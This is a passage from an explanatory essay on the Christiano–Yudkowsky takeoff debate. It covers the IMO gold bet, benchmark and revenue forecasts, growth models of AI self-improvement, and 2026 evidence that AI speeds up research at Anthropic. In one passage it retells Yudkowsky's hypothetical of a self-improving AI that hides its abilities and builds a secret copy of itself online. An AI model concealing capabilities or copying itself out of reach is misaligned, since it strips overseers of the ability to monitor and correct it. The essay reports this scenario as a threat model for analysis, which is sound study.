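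Luck also affected the result. Gold required 35 points in 2025, so each model would have missed it if it had solved one problem fewer. Because the bet was scored all-or-nothing, Christiano would then have gained an eighth of a bit instead of losing a whole bit, even though the models would have been almost as capable.

How surprising the gold medals were depended on when people made their forecasts. In 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Soon after the terms appeared, a trader pushed the Manifold market down from 58% to 40%. By May 2025, two months before the gold medals, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 82%. By then, people who had followed the silver medal and the first reasoning models mostly expected gold.

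### What Christiano said he would conclude

Christiano wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He would take the result as evidence that the pace of takeoff depends more on engineering effort and what people choose to work on than on slow, smooth scaling.

Raising the probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50% multiplies its odds by about 2.3. The revenue test that Christiano proposed in 2023 currently multiplies the odds of a *slow* takeoff by about three, so his two published rules nearly cancel out. But he had also said he would update somewhat less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. By 2023 he had raised his probability of a fast takeoff to between 40% and 50% for other reasons.

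He also wrote that a gold medal would be weak evidence about how well extrapolating trends works, because theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, and about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

He wrote this before the result, and it fits the 2024 silver medal well. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 were specialised systems, and a large laboratory, DeepMind, had put serious effort into a neglected problem, much as it had with Go.

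Christiano's exemption for neglected fields fits the gold medals poorly. Willison describes Google's entry as a custom research model, but it was a version of Gemini, one of the products on which the largest AI companies compete hardest. It worked in ordinary language, as chatbots do, and didn't need the problems translated into a formal language. The relevant investment was therefore the money going into reasoning models, not the small amount spent on theorem proving.

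Even without the exemption, the result gives little support to the idea of a sudden leap, and Christiano mainly misjudged the pace of progress. Two competitors reached the same score on the same five problems within days of each other, a year after an AI score of 28. In early 2022, OpenAI had also announced a prover that solved two IMO problems. These results are too few, and the systems too different, to establish a trend, but weaker systems did appear over several years, and no single competitor was ahead at the end.

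However, the way Christiano misjudged olympiad progress does support Yudkowsky's view. Christiano had planned to extrapolate roughly linearly from the results of earlier theorem provers, allowing for an initial period of easy gains. He guessed that after five years automated solvers would solve about 10% of the olympiad's shortlisted problems, excluding geometry and some inequalities. Then general-purpose models arrived from outside the field. Yudkowsky had said in 2021 that world-ending technology might produce no big jump on established tasks at first, but scale much faster on some task that was not yet popular. Olympiad proofs are a harmless example of that pattern, and they suggest that a slow trend in one neglected subject is a poor guide to how general models will perform there.

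### Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue

As with the olympiad, AI progress on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, beat expectations. In August 2021, when the best model scored 6.9%, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, published forecasts from a panel of paid forecasters. Their median forecast was 12.7% for June 2022 and about 52% for June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, close to the panel's forecast for June 2025.

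The panel's forecast for MATH was badly wrong, but the error is weaker evidence of a jump in capability than its size suggests. The benchmark was only five months old when Steinhardt published the forecasts, so the forecasters had almost no trend to extrapolate. The score rose by about 2.6 logits in fifteen months, less than half as fast as scores later rose on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath Tier 4.

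By the end of 2024, forecasters had become much better at predicting benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reviewed the 421 responses. The respondents were not typical of the public. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome above 10%.

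| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
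| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was nearly exact for two of the benchmarks and clearly wrong only for Cybench and, to a lesser degree, OSWorld. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters erred on Cybench because some reasoned from how hard the test looked instead of extending the trend in its scores, and others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might draw scrutiny.

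The best score on the FrontierMath benchmark rose from 2% to 24% when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. Ajeya Cotra had submitted her survey forecasts about a week earlier. She came third in the survey, and in her own review she found that she had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath. The jump surprised her, but it broke no established trend because the benchmark was less than two months old.

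The forecasts were furthest off on revenue. The median forecaster expected about half of what the three companies were earning at the end of 2025, and Cotra's guess of about $17 billion was hardly better. Part of the error came from the starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied that revenue would multiply by 3.4. The same growth from the corrected figure would have given about $22 billion, so the starting figure accounts for roughly half of the error in proportional terms.

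The rest of the error came from underestimating revenue growth, which was about 4.8-fold in the year. Two readings a year apart can't show whether revenue rose steadily or in a few large steps. Even so, people who expected AI to transform the world within a decade or so had underestimated how much money it would soon make. That supports Christiano's prediction of large revenue before AGI. His prediction of widespread alarm has less support, since forecasters expected about three times as much public concern as the polls found.

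The survey also covered OpenAI's ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high, which it did. Many forecasters had argued that models could not invent new threats, but overlooked that models might help people with little training carry out known ones.

Cotra's median forecasts for the end of 2026 were a top ECI score of 169 and combined annualized revenue of $110 billion for the same three companies. By November the top score was 174, although Epoch AI had changed its method since her forecast, and OpenAI and Anthropic together already had annualized revenue of about $118 billion. Both results are above her medians, but the revenue is well within the range she gave a 60% chance, $60 billion to $300 billion.

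### Who predicted better?

In a 2025 online discussion, a commenter who had reread part of the 2021 debate rated Christiano slightly ahead of Yudkowsky. The commenter credited Christiano with expecting larger investment, revenue and economic effects before AGI, and a smoother improvement in AI programming, but thought he had been wrong about Nvidia and that Yudkowsky had won the olympiad bet. The commenter found the comparison difficult because Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions.

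The transcript supports this verdict on investment. Christiano described a world in which Google spends hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, speculation raises the value of AI companies, and a rapid expansion of chip manufacturing raises the price of its inputs. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Spending and valuations have since come much closer to what Christiano described, but revenue is still far below the trillions he expected.

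The passage on programming is less clearly in Christiano's favour. He expected a series of "crappy coding assistants", each slightly less crappy than the last, and progress since then looks roughly like that. But he also guessed that OpenAI's Codex, an early programming model, might quickly reach something under $10 million a year in revenue and then double every year. Doubling from $10 million in 2021 gives $160 million in 2025. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that Claude Code, its programming agent, had reached a run rate of $1 billion within six months of general release.

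Yudkowsky had suggested that he should win if income from such tools looked "jumpier" than a smooth exponential. They never agreed on how to measure this, and Christiano warned that the size of each jump would depend on when companies released their models. Christiano's guess about income was too low, but this does little to support Yudkowsky's view, which also allowed for stagnation.

Christiano was wrong about Nvidia. He estimated that the company's lead over competitors let it charge ten times what its chips would otherwise cost. He expected that lead to shrink, the price of computation to fall, and Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, rose from about 65% in the financial year of the debate to about 75% three years later.

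Nvidia, which the commenter mentioned as an aside, is relevant to the argument about crowded fields. It kept its lead while some of the world's richest companies were trying to reduce their dependence on its chips. Developers of AI models have lost their leads within months, so the argument fits models better than the chips they run on. Yudkowsky made no forecast of his own about Nvidia, and Christiano had told him that without one he could not later claim the result as a success.

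Yudkowsky scored some results himself during the debate. In October 2021 he called one result "an iota of evidence" for Christiano. Two weeks later, in Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), he brought up EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought that, if the report was true, it falsified Christiano's view as applied to the most AGI-like part of current research. He made both judgements before 2022, and neither rested on a probability he had stated beforehand.

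Some readers doubted that anyone could score the debate. One commenter objected that, without dated probabilities, Yudkowsky's claims to have foreseen events were too loose to count as a track record. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, replied that critics were using equally loose evidence to say his record was bad. The 2025 verdict has the same problem, because most of Christiano's successful predictions were also descriptions without numbers. The olympiad bet is the main exception, because both men gave a probability years in advance. The one who gave the higher probability of rapid progress was right.

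## AI systems that speed up AI research

Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected fairly steady progress in the near term and very rapid change once AI far surpassed people. They disagreed most about the period in between, when AI takes over improving AI. Christiano expected research to speed up over several years. Yudkowsky expected the decisive part to happen too quickly for anyone to respond. Evidence from inside Anthropic in 2026 suggests AI is speeding up AI research there, though most of the details are secret.

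### The feedback argument

In 2018 AI Impacts described the argument for an intelligence explosion. Intelligence comes mainly from human brains, which technology has hardly improved. AI could work on AI itself, so each improvement would make the next one easier and faster. To people watching, this could look like a discontinuity, though strictly it would not be one, because each step would be only a little faster than the one before. This process could also start well before AI reaches general human-level ability, because it requires only skill at developing AI.

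AI Impacts replied that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely become fast and persistent enough to dominate. A growing city, for example, attracts workers who make it grow further, until rents and traffic slow its growth. The group knew of no strong reason to expect AI to be an exception.

Yudkowsky thought self-improvement was unlike anything in human experience, because people can't read the source code of their own minds, or copy themselves and experiment on the copies. In his 2021 comments (Yudkowsky and Christiano), he described one possibility among many, in which an AI tentatively helps a laboratory build smaller AIs. The laboratory then has the next version work on itself, which produces a much better AI builder. The excited developers give it ten times as much computation, and it becomes deeply general, hides its abilities and builds a secret copy elsewhere on the internet.

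Christiano argued in 2018 that AI that is mediocre at improving AI would come before AI that is great at it. In Yudkowsky's story, a mediocre system also comes first, but it makes little difference before its successor takes over. They therefore disagree about how much the weaker systems speed up research, and for how long.

### When growth fades and when it runs away

A simple equation shows what the answer depends on:

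growth rate of A = k × N × A^(s − d)

Here A is the capability of AI systems, N is the amount of human effort and computing power used in research, and k is a constant. The exponent s measures how strongly better AI raises research output, and d measures how much harder progress becomes as the easy ideas run out. When A doubles, research output grows by a factor of 2^s, but the added difficulty divides the resulting growth by 2^d.

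The table holds N constant and assumes that the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| s − d | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months | Growth fades |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | Growth stays exponential |
| +0.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months | Growth runs away |

In the last row, A would become infinite after about 41 months. Like the hyperbola fitted to the Royal Navy's ships, this curve must stop holding before that point, but A could follow it long enough to have important effects.

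In practice, companies keep hiring people and buying chips. If N grows at a steady rate n and s is smaller than d, growth eventually settles at n ÷ (d − s). Without help from AI, it would settle at n ÷ d, so the loop multiplies the pace of progress by d ÷ (d − s). At half the strength it needs to sustain itself, the loop doubles the pace. At 90% of that strength, it makes progress ten times as fast, and at 99%, a hundred times as fast.

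AI can therefore speed up research a great deal without starting a runaway process. The formula behaves like Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. A slightly better design changes little when s is far below the threshold, but has an enormous effect when s is close to it. Christiano's view implies that s rises over years, with visible effects along the way. On Yudkowsky's view, one new design could raise s from well below the threshold to above it.

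### Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, which presents a quantitative model of the kind AI Impacts had wanted. The blog Astral Codex Ten explains how the model works.

Davidson ranks AI systems by effective compute, which is the computation used to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. He estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all human jobs than one that can do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. His estimates range from ten times to a billion times as much, with ten thousand times among the most likely. He counts an AI as able to do a job if it is intelligent enough in principle, even if no company has deployed it.

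Two feedback loops speed up the transition. Impressive AI attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI also does a growing share of the research on software and chips. One of Davidson's examples shows how strong the second loop could become:

1. If 20,000 researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years.
2. If progress is a hundred times harder by the time of AGI, a doubling will take 4 million researcher-years.
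3. Training an AI takes far more computation than running it, so a tenth of the computing power used to train the first AGI could run 100 million copies.
4. If each copy does as much as one researcher, the next doubling takes about two weeks, which Davidson rounds up to a month.

The example assumes that 100 million workers can divide the research among themselves without waiting for experiments or chips. Davidson's full model allows for such bottlenecks with a standard economic formula. In its simplest form, with equal weight on research labour L and computing power K, it is:

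output = (½ L^ρ + ½ K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits output however plentiful the other is. Davidson used −0.5, based on similar cases in economics. If the inputs are given equal weights for illustration, ten times as much labour with the same computing power multiplies output by 2.3, and unlimited labour multiplies it by at most 4.

Even with these bottlenecks, the transition takes only about three years in Davidson's central estimate, with explosive progress afterward. If effective compute has to grow ten-thousandfold in that time, it grows more than twentyfold a year, but the model has no sudden jumps, so every intermediate system still exists for a while.

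The model has 16 main parameters and about 50 others, many of them guesses. Astral Codex Ten found that changing most of them changed the date of AGI but did not prevent the explosion. Severe bottlenecks, large losses from having many researchers work in parallel, or the model's "conservative" settings could prevent it.

Davidson also assumes that AI becomes steadily more capable as effective compute increases. Yudkowsky's side thinks somebody may find a new kind of AI that works far better than deep learning, in which case estimates based on today's methods would no longer apply. Davidson's model leaves out that possibility, so it can't show that a sudden leap is unlikely.

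### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). That figure is for August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. The models may have overrated Claude's contribution, and outsiders can't check the ratings.

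The share of research work that AI does is also different from how much it speeds up research. If AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research becomes 1 ÷ (1 − f) times as fast. Doing 26% of the work instantly would therefore make research only 1.35 times as fast. This is a case of Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

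Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic adopted in May, and human code review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that AI agents have worked more hours than Anthropic's staff since March 2026. The agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for people to give instructions, make decisions or approve something. The share of interactive sessions spent on setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

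More code doesn't necessarily lead to better research. Thomas Kwa of METR considers the case in which coding can't replace any other part of the work. If the rest took half of researchers' time, even instant coding would at most double their output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his analysis. When code is easier to write, a team can also test more ideas, but a smaller proportion of them may be worth testing.

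### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic's models have recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3. Other ways of analysing the benchmark scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR says the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier progress was better than its scores showed, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*,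 2026).

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but that none of these explains why it has lasted. Anthropic's redactions prevent readers from checking much of this. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's co-founders, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving competitors a road map. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI is speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

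Employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers the polls very weak evidence. Even if the employees were right, individual productivity could rise this much more than the company's progress. In the example with equal weights on labour and computing power, 12 times as much labour raises output only 2.4 times.

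The growth equation gives a rough estimate of the loop's strength. If AI accounts for 80% of a rise from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. For a loop that has settled at a steady pace, this makes s a little over 40% of d. METR's wider range, from 1.3 to 3, gives roughly 20% to 60%. All of these are below the threshold for runaway growth.

In September, Cunningham and colleagues had also judged that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. But nobody knows whether the pace at Anthropic has settled. This calculation understates the loop's strength if the pace is still rising, and overstates it if AI gave only a one-time boost.

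Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR found no convincing sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. However, METR is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

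Naam found much slower progress on real research tasks at OpenAI, but that finding covers only four months and measures what AI can finish by itself. Anthropic's speed-up came mainly from AI assisting people, so both findings can be right.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at observed or expected progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. As Cotra explains, the acceleration must also plausibly come from AI and not from computation or other inputs.

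In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic did not believe that its models had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that its mid-July models already had. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration due to AI, although the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to thezvi.

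On 9 November, Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The next day, the company declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that Anthropic based this declaration on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The declaration supersedes the September finding, but because it is partly a forecast, it adds little evidence of a speed-up beyond METR's estimate.

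The acceleration surprised people who study it. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. But METR's figures show a steeper slope that has lasted about a year, not a jump.

### From twofold to tenfold

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. If METR's estimate is right, AI that is still a mediocre researcher has already roughly doubled the pace of progress at a leading company. Christiano's argument predicts this speedup, which is larger than the one the tentative helper in Yudkowsky's story achieved. But Yudkowsky's main claim is about a later threshold that no known system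 has reached, so the evidence neither confirms nor refutes it.

If AI does a growing share of research instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, we would expect research to accelerate most steeply late in the process, when little of the work is left for people.

| Share of research that AI does | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times as fast |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
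| 95% | 20 times |

If the share rose by 10 percentage points every six months, research would take 18 months to go from twice to five times its original speed, but only six more to reach ten times. Even if machines take over scientific tasks gradually, as Garfinkel expected, the pace of research could rise sharply when few tasks are left. Real AI research also takes time and computing power, so the rise would be less steep than in the table.

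An abrupt transition would look different from both the table and the past year. The speed-up due to AI would jump from twofold or less to about tenfold within a few months, without a matching increase in computing power and without months at threefold or fivefold in between. Models would then gain 12.5 points a month on the ECI, ten times the recent rate of 15 points a year. That monthly gain equals the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the speed-up instead rose through threefold and fivefold over several years, with rival companies close behind, Christiano's account would fit much better.

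Public measures might miss an abrupt transition at first. METR's time-horizon tasks are already too easy for the best models, and Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. Much of the evidence for the current speed-up comes from three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026 and had not released when METR reported. A tenfold speed-up would probably appear first in unreleased models, and outsiders would learn about it in time only if the company let them see the results.
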